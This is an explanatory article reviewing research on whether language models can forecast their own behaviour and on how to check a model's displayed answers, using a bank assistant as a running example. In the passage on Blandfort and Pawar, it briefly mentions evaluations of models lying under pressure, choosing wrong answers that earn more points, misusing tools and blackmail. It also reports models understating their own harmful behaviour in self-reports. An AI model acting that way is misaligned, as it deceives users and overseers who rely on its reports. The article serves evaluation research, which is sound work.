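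The last step is needed because a model can forecast its own behaviour accurately without self-knowledge. If the bank's model predicts that it would give in 10% of the time, and it does, it may only have described how AI assistants usually behave. The tester can check this by asking a different model to forecast the first one's behaviour, or by asking the first model the same question about AI systems in general. A model's forecast about itself is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than these other forecasts.

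In *AgentTime* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 forecast how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, and did the tasks in separate runs. Most forecasts were too high, including 83% of Sol's and 63% of Fable's. All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median working times were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. The matching forecasts seem to reflect a shared idea of how long such tasks take rather than each model's knowledge of its own speed, though equal medians could hide differences on individual tasks.

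### Keeping the forecast out of the conversation

A language model produces each reply from all the text in the conversation so far, so a prediction of its answer that stays in the conversation can affect whether it comes true.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time. Forecasts chosen by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Now suppose the forecast appears in the same conversation as the answer, where a forecast of yes raises the chance of yes to 80% and a forecast of no lowers it to 40%. The coin's forecasts of yes are now right 80% of the time and its forecasts of no 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, even though its forecasts aren't based on any information about the model.

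Marcus Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured a similar influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess a game?" He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, asked another question about the same subject, and measured how much the inserted answer changed the odds of a yes. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, so it must have caused the change. The effect appeared in all 22 open models he tested. In each model, suppressing a single direction in the internal activations removed at least 83% of the effect.

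An earlier answer doesn't always make a model more likely to repeat it. In one version of Qwen3, strengthening the internal trace of a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely for 96% of questions, and changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) could reverse the effect. If displayed forecasts work in the same way, the same forecast could be self-affirming under one system prompt and self-undermining under another.

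That remains a guess, because Marcus Armstrong tested earlier answers, not forecasts. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put models' stated preferences into the system prompt, and this did not reliably bring the models' choices into line with those preferences. So a tester can't assume that a displayed forecast will pull the answer towards it, or correct for the pull by a fixed amount. Asking for the forecast and the answer in separate conversations avoids this problem. It also stops the model from answering first and then copying that answer as its "forecast".

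### Forecasts that would fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the test with more controls than usual. Their nine evaluations of behaviour covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, extreme scenarios such as blackmail, and two kinds of behaviour by an airline's service agent. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

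Each evaluation consists of many situations. In the pushback test, each situation is a school or university subject in which the model answers 20 questions. A user then insists that a different option is right, and the test measures how often the model drops a correct answer. The model forecasts this rate for every subject. Its score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that gives the same forecast for every situation scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0 on the pushback test because it predicted that it would never give in.

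| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact items improved the models' forecasts about themselves a good deal, but asking about AI agents in general, with the same items shown, worked about as well. The generic question scored +0.28 and the question about themselves +0.24, a difference within the margin of error. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The best forecast, at +0.53, was the average of how the other models had behaved, which used no input from the model itself.

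Giving a model its own past results also raised the score, from +0.04 to +0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 when it read the same results. The useful information therefore seems to have been in the record and available to any reader.

These comparisons mean little if all the models behave alike, because there is then nothing distinctive to know about any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model. It was only about 4% for factual accuracy, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, but about 97% for the airline agent's breaches of policy. The failure on the airline test is therefore more informative about self-knowledge, although the model saw only the opening of a long exchange.

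They also compared each model's item-by-item forecasts with every model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts made from the exact items still helped a little in predicting the model's own behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.12). That remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge or from details in the items that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

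Asking the model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general reliably changed the level of its forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, it lowered forecasts made from a description by 15 percentage points and forecasts made from the exact items by 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, it raised the forecast.

The wording may explain part of this. "Would you do this?" can sound like a request for a policy, so "I would not" is a natural reply, whereas a question about agents in general is about frequency. In a follow-up experiment on wording, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about agents in general. "I would never do that" should therefore not reassure the bank much. The bank would do at least as well to ask how often a capable AI agent would give in, though the answers to the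 two questions rank situations somewhat differently, so one set is not simply a corrected version of the other.

The larger models didn't have detectably better self-knowledge. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Some correlations rest on only seven situations, so individual results are noisy. Blandfort and Pawar made 13 predictions before scoring the final test. Nine held, including the ones about the generic question, the other models' answers and the flattering bias. One held partly, and three did not hold, including the strongest version of their claim about model size.

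### Training a model on its own record

If models predict their own answers poorly, developers could try training them to do better. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, training them further on a small set of examples. In each example, they gave the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer yes to. The correct answer was the rate they had measured for that model.

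They then tested each model on new kinds of question, using its "acquiescence gap". This is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying yes than when it means saying no. The correlation between Gemma's forecasts of its own gap and its actual gap rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

But training the models to forecast their answers also changed those answers, because the same weights produce both. Gemma's gap moved by only 0.05 on average, while Llama's moved by 0.27. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the fine-tuned Llama's forecasts partly describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. They call this a fixed-point problem, and it has the same form as the newspaper's repeated corrections to its poll. Developers could measure the changed model, train on the new record, and measure again, until the model's behaviour after training matches the record it was trained on.

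A model's score can also rise without the model gaining self-knowledge. On the demographic-bias test, fine-tuning raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its actual behaviour by 0.22. But it also raised the correlation between the other models' average behaviour and Llama's by 0.13, and that average is calculated without asking Llama anything. Llama had become more like the other models, which made it easier for anyone to predict. At most the remaining 0.09 could be new self-knowledge, and across the four models such gains did not spread consistently to the other evaluations.

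### Predicting the next reply

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a property of a single hypothetical reply, such as what its second character would be if someone asked the model to complete "Near the summits of Mount". They asked about a property because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer. The model had to respond at once, without writing out any reasoning.

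Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own answers about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, and the predictions improved. To test whether the examples alone explained the improvement, they fine-tuned other models on the same examples.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
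|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable of the two. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues attribute the difference to **privileged access**, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

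Researchers also sampled a model's answers to 1,000 prompts, 20 times each, and compared how often it gave each kind of answer with how often it predicted it would. Training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training a different model on Llama's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples showed only the most likely answer, so Llama can't have learned from them how often it gave other answers.

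The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies written by Claude, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a description of itself.

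Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the hypothetical question, a model may internally compute the start of its reply ("Fuji") and then read off the property ("u"). That would explain why the method failed for properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. The method also gave no advantage on questions like the bank's. Llama predicted whether it would switch its answer after "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, with the same training, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

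A sceptic can accept these numbers and still doubt the explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. If so, a near-identical copy should predict the model's answers just as well. The objection matters if someone wants evidence that a model observes its own workings, but less if they only want to know what it will answer.

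### Predicting a word or a conclusion

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for self-prediction in models without any special training. They define introspection in terms of the model's policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each possible next word a after the text s. Let f be some feature of the model's behaviour, such as the second word of its reply. The model is **f-introspective** if it can accurately compute

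f(π(a | s), s)

directly, without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. So a model can be introspective about its second word but not about its tenth, or about whether it will be rude.

Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, and they report scores for ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
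| K-th word | Name a particular word of the reply it would give | 38% to 60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Forecast which of two actions it would favour after step-by-step reasoning | 54% to 70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of several similar questions led to a reply it wrote | 36% to 61% |
| Heads-up | Guess a secret word from clues written by another run of itself | 91% to 99% |

Across the tasks, models generally scored higher on questions about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). Models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on another. Llama, for example, had the best scores on the k-th word and dilemma tasks but was in the middle on prompt reconstruction.

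Some of the scores are hard to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix describe the tests differently. The main text gives k as 1 to 10, but the appendix gives 1 to 3, and the opening words of a reply are presumably easier to predict. For prompt reconstruction, the main text describes five candidate questions and the appendix shows three. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with five and 33% with three, so a score of 36% could be well above chance or barely above it.

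Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason through each dilemma and recorded the probability it finally gave to each action. In separate runs, they asked it either to predict that conclusion without reasoning or to give its immediate opinion. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned conclusions than the immediate opinions were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its conclusion before working it out.

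That seems too strong, because closeness was measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the model gives an action 80% probability after reasoning, but 99% in its immediate opinion. The divergence is 0.43, while a forecast of 50%, which contains no information, has a divergence of only 0.19. A prompt that only made the model less confident could therefore produce the same kind of improvement. Asking GPT-5.2 what *another* careful model would conclude would help to separate self-knowledge from caution.

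### Habits and single replies

Later work has added evidence on both sides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped outside predictors more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. This held for every model family tested. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain another model.

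*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to have random preferences, then asked the models about those preferences in separate conversations. After more training on accurate self-reports, the models' reports correlated with their actual preferences at about 0.75 in areas the training hadn't covered. Untrained models could not guess these preferences, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Still, the models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences without observing how they made a choice.

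By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared self-trained and cross-trained versions of two 8-billion-parameter models. It tested claims about how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one each time. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed a similar test for "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. It concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but isn't universal or reliable.

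Much of the disagreement comes from studies asking about different things. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a feature of one short reply to a given prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something across many situations. They repeated the 2024 training on four newer models and showed that the first ability can improve while the second barely changes. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy about single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

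They hypothesise that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activations already contain much of what will determine its next reply, so training only has to connect that information to a forecast. A habit such as "gives in to 12% of customers" isn't computed in any single reply, so on this hypothesis training can only add it as a separate fact. That would explain why training on habits doesn't generalise well.

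In a side experiment that fits this account, Blandfort and Pawar showed models exact questions on factual subjects and asked how another named model would do. The forecasts matched the forecaster's own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model answering it, and some of that work seems to affect the forecast even when the forecast is about another model. The effect is only suggestive, because it didn't hold up when they looked for a related advantage in their final test data. If the effect is real, a model's reaction to a question's exact wording would be more informative than its opinion of its own character.

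### Relying on a self-prediction

For a short reply, there is rarely any need for a forecast, because the bank can run the prompt and look. Self-predictions are tempting when the real situation is too costly or dangerous to stage. The bank can then test the model's forecasts on related situations that it *can* stage:

1. **Choose about 100 situations**, as close as possible to the one that matters. With only 20, a correlation of 0.44 is within the range that chance produces. With 100, that limit falls to about 0.2.
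2. **Run each one at least 20 times**, in fresh conversations and with the settings used for real customers. Twenty runs measure a rate near 50% only to within about 22 percentage points, which is enough to rank situations that differ widely. If one particular rate matters, 400 runs narrow this to about five points.
3. **Collect the forecasts in separate conversations.** Show the model the exact wording of each situation and ask several times, with any answer options in both orders.
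4. **Run the controls on the same situations.** Ask the model about capable AI agents in general, and ask at least two other models to forecast its behaviour. Include the other models' measured behaviour if it is available, and a rule that always guesses the most common result.
5. **Score everything on situations that played no part in choosing the prompts.** Record whether forecasts of harmful behaviour run too low, as well as how well they rank the situations.

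The self-prediction can be trusted as self-knowledge if it beats every control by a margin whose 95% interval excludes zero. It is worth acting on if it is also accurate enough for the decision. The self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* do not meet the first condition. The trained models in *Looking Inward* meet it when compared with other models, but they were right only about half the time.

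If asking about AI agents in general predicts the assistant's behaviour just as well, the bank can still use the answer as a rough forecast. But it can't use the answer to choose between two suppliers' models, because an answer about AI agents in general applies equally to both.

A forecast of "never" needs the most evidence. Even if the model behaves well in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day for a bank with 10,000 such conversations daily. The bank should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or the bank rewrites the system prompt, since either can change the model's behaviour without changing its prediction.

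## Asking a language model whether its displayed answer is right

Suppose the bank's assistant has told a customer that a transfer will arrive on Friday, and the customer asks, "Are you sure?" The correct answer doesn't depend on what the assistant says next, but the word "Friday" is now in the conversation and can influence the reply.

The displayed answer, "Friday," can be evidence. If the assistant looked up the payment schedule before answering, and the schedule is no longer in its context, the answer is the only record of the lookup left there. The answer can also act as a commitment, if the model tends to repeat what it has already said, or as a position to defend, if the model produces reasons for Friday without checking the date again. Only its value as evidence is a good reason to keep the answer. If the model answered in one step, without a lookup or calculation, rereading the answer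 adds no information.

A customer's "Are you sure?" hints at an error, because people tend to ask it when something looks wrong. Suppose customers ask it after 40% of the assistant's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers, they challenge eight right ones and eight wrong ones, so a challenged answer has a 50% chance of being right. If a tester asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question gives no information about whether the answer is right, and the chance stays at 80%. The model receives the same words in both cases. *Certainty robustness* (2026), which proposes a benchmark built on this prompt, counts a model that drops a correct answer as unstable or too deferential to the user's hint.

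### When a challenge raises accuracy

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When challenged, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones. It gains six right answers and loses eight, which leaves 78. The challenge lowers accuracy even though the assistant is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

Let a be the accuracy before the challenge, r the share of wrong answers that become right, and b the share of right answers that become wrong. Accuracy afterwards is a + (1 − a)r − ab, so the challenge helps only if

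r/b > a/(1 − a).

At 80% accuracy, r has to be more than four times b. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times b, so a challenge that turns 6% of the right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error.

For the rates in the example, the break-even accuracy is r/(r + b), or 75%. If the customer kept asking and the rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 80% to 78%, then to 76.8%, and keep falling towards 75%. An assistant that started at 60% would rise towards the same figure. In practice, the rates would probably change, since errors that survive one challenge are likely to be harder to correct.

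Customers get better results by challenging only the answers they doubt. If 60% of those answers are right, then at the same rates the assistant corrects 12 wrong answers and changes six right ones to wrong ones for every 100 challenges.

Whether the model changes its answer is also informative. In the example, 14 answers change and 86 don't, assuming that no wrong answer turns into a different wrong one. About 84% of the unchanged answers are right. Of the 14 that change, eight were right before and six are right afterward, so the asker should look those up rather than trust either version. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests trusting an answer more if the model keeps it when asked to reconsider. But it found that the wording of the prompt materially affected how often models changed their answers, so the significance of a kept answer may depend on the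 wording.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of a model's earlier answer by deleting it from the context, which can't be done with people. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either displayed that choice or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also gave advice from a fictional language model, with a stated accuracy of anything from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, disagreed with it or had its answer blanked out. Gemma then made a final choice. It answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of the experiment.

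| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | close to 0% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

With no advice and the first answer hidden, changes come only from randomness in the model's choices and small differences between the prompts, so 12% isn't a target for a good model. Gemma's confidence gives clearer evidence of a bias. With no advice, its confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right on average when the choice was hidden and 21 percentage points too high when it was visible, though the prompt gave it no new information in either case.

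When the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and then replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the displayed answer. The bias also disappeared when the prompt said that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a tendency to stay consistent with one's own choices, not from anchoring on any visible answer.

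Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. A shift 2.58 times as large would take the model in the example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Together, the two biases explain how a model can keep its answer when left alone but change it easily when a user objects. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when the answers were visible.

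### Errors in a model's own text

A model that sticks with a wrong answer may not know any better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate not knowing from not correcting. Tsui inserted the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The **blind spot** is

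1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models that weren't trained for long reasoning was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct mistakes they had let stand. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, had little or no blind spot.

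| Model | Accuracy after an inserted error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In five ordinary sets of chat examples, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 traces from one of those sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

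These results don't show that adding "Wait" helps in general. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that changed whatever it had written would do well. In terms of the earlier formula, the benchmark measures r but not b. Tsui also acknowledges that the comparison changes two things at once, since moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message also lets the model respond in a new turn instead of having to interrupt itself.

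The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented those errors as somebody else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Many of the inserted errors were ones a model would rarely make, such as getting 1 + 1 wrong. The models' own errors presumably come more often from missing knowledge, and moving an error to another message doesn't supply that knowledge.

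### What a stated confidence predicts

The customer could ask how likely an answer is to be right instead of challenging it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and measured the probability of the word "True". In *Not One Belief* (2026), Tran describes large models as fairly well calibrated on many of these tasks. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right.

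The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant makes calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points.

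The confidence a model states in words may not even be mainly an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later the models were shown each answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". They were not told about this choice until after they had stated their confidence.

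Kumaran measured how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model would keep from those it would withdraw. The measure (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the first group has a higher confidence than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In four models without long reasoning, stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness. It usually scored higher for the later choice to keep or withdraw the answer, by as much as 0.26. Confidence calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, and usually about the same for the later choice.

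Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. If the bank's assistant says it is 90% sure the money will arrive on Friday, the customer has learned more about whether the assistant will stand by that answer than about when the money will arrive. The answer probabilities would be more useful, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

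### Rereading and outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models rarely improved their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no work showing successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted language model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

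Tran's experiments help to explain why. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, the second time after a request to answer again, and tried several ways to repair the answers:

| What Tran tried | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| More requests to answer again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| A fresh conversation | 0 of 81 |
| Permission to abstain | 0 of 81 |
| Telling the model the correct answer | 75% to 95% |

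When allowed to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. These 81 errors were unusually persistent, because Tran had left out any that the first repeat request fixed. Still, replications with four models gave similar results, with a repair rate below 15% for every method that didn't supply an answer.

Telling a model the correct answer isn't a check, since whoever does so must already know it. Telling models plausible wrong answers turned many of their right answers into wrong ones. Retrieval is closer to a check. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer, they corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. When the sentence didn't contain it, they corrected at most 16%.

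A model that rereads its answer checks it with the same weights that produced it. Running a program or a proof checker gives a result that the model didn't generate. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, but a separate proof checker only has to verify the proof it is given.

An outside check can also protect right answers, because the model needs to revise only the answers that fail. Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs, 80 of which work. Tests catch 15 of the 20 faulty programs and pass the other 85, and the assistant repairs five of the 15. Accuracy rises to 85%, even though the assistant repaired a smaller share of its errors than in the earlier example, where accuracy fell. The tests still miss five faulty programs, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one the user wanted.

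### Choosing how to ask

The simplest precaution is to ask for the check in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and rate whether the fixes were correct, then ran the projects' own tests to see which ones worked. When a model rated its fix in a new conversation, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same reply. The bias mainly raised the ratings of fixes that didn't work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code it hadn't written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format, so developers who tested a reviewer only on other models' code would not notice the problem.

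More reasoning doesn't seem to remove this bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, and found no consistent improvement. Tsui got better results with reasoning models, perhaps because those models could correct an error while still working on the answer.

A fresh conversation is much less useful for a question of fact. Khullar's reviewers had code to inspect, whereas Tran's model had to recall the fact again, and it made the same mistakes. Letting the model reason the second time may not help either. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model first answered directly, then solved the same question with full reasoning and often reached the same wrong answer again. Agreement between two separate runs is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to look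 the answer up.

Askers can also hide who wrote the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked how confident the model was in them. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers tested all four options for each question, regardless of which one the model would have chosen, so putting an answer in the model's own turn was enough to raise its confidence in that answer.

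Moving the answer to the user's message brought confidence closer to accuracy, mainly by lowering confidence that was too high, but some overconfidence remained. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average totals only fell from 198–315% to 135–243%. Some of the prompts also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so the move may not account for the whole difference.

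It is less clear whether *telling* the model who wrote an answer matters. In the latitude experiment, crediting the visible answer to another model removed the bias. But Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author of insecure code in a fresh conversation typically changed a model's ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Perhaps naming an author can remove the bias caused by seeing an answer in the model's own turn, but can't create that bias elsewhere. An asker can avoid the issue by pasting the answer into a new conversation as "a proposed answer", without naming an author.

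The question should not suggest which verdict the asker expects. Tran cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a plain "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In Tran's own tests, "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers without correcting wrong ones. Tran's request to answer again wasn't neutral either, since Tran told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. "Is this answer right or wrong, and what shows it?" would be more neutral, and the asker can add that every answer gets the same question.

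Wording probably matters most where a model can't easily verify an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and the models abandoned them more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics.

An external check has the best evidence behind it, provided that it bears on the question. In the worst case Tran measured, retrieved sentences that lacked the correct answer turned 70% of a model's right answers into wrong ones. At that rate, the assistant in the earlier example would keep 24 of its 80 right answers. Checking first that a sentence contained the correct answer prevented much of this harm, but that requires knowing the answer. When Tran used a filter without access to the answer, the system corrected few errors. For the transfer, the bank can avoid the problem by having its software take the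 date from the payment record and give it to the customer.
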